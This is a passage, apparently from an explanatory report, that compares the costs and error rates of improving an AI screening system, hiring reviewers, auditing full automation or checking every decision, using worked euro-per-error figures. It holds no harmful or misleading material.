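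Improving the AI works better than hiring in this comparison, but the gain may not last. Naito cites research suggesting that reviewers need higher pay to stay vigilant as the AI improves. A better AI may also lead people to produce more. In Naito's example, applications to an agency triple while better screening halves the agency's error rate, so the number of harmful approvals rises by half.

Full automation with audits saves the most time, but nearly every error takes effect and stands until someone appeals or the auditor finds it. It isn't an option where the law requires human oversight. Elsewhere, the choice depends mainly on what an error costs. Checking everything takes 43.5 more hours a day than the audit and stops 13 more errors, which is about 3.3 hours per error, or roughly 130 euros if an hour of staff time costs 40 euros. That is worth spending to prevent a mistake that costs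 a claimant 3,000 euros in benefits, but not to prevent a misfiled document that anyone can correct in a minute.

The comparison changes if reviewers doing a full check catch only 20% of seeded errors, even when they take as long as they like. Checking everything would then stop fewer than four more errors a day than the audit, and each extra error caught would take more than ten hours of additional review. Hiring more reviewers would be poor value, and if the mistakes were serious, the employer should fix the AI or give those cases back to people.
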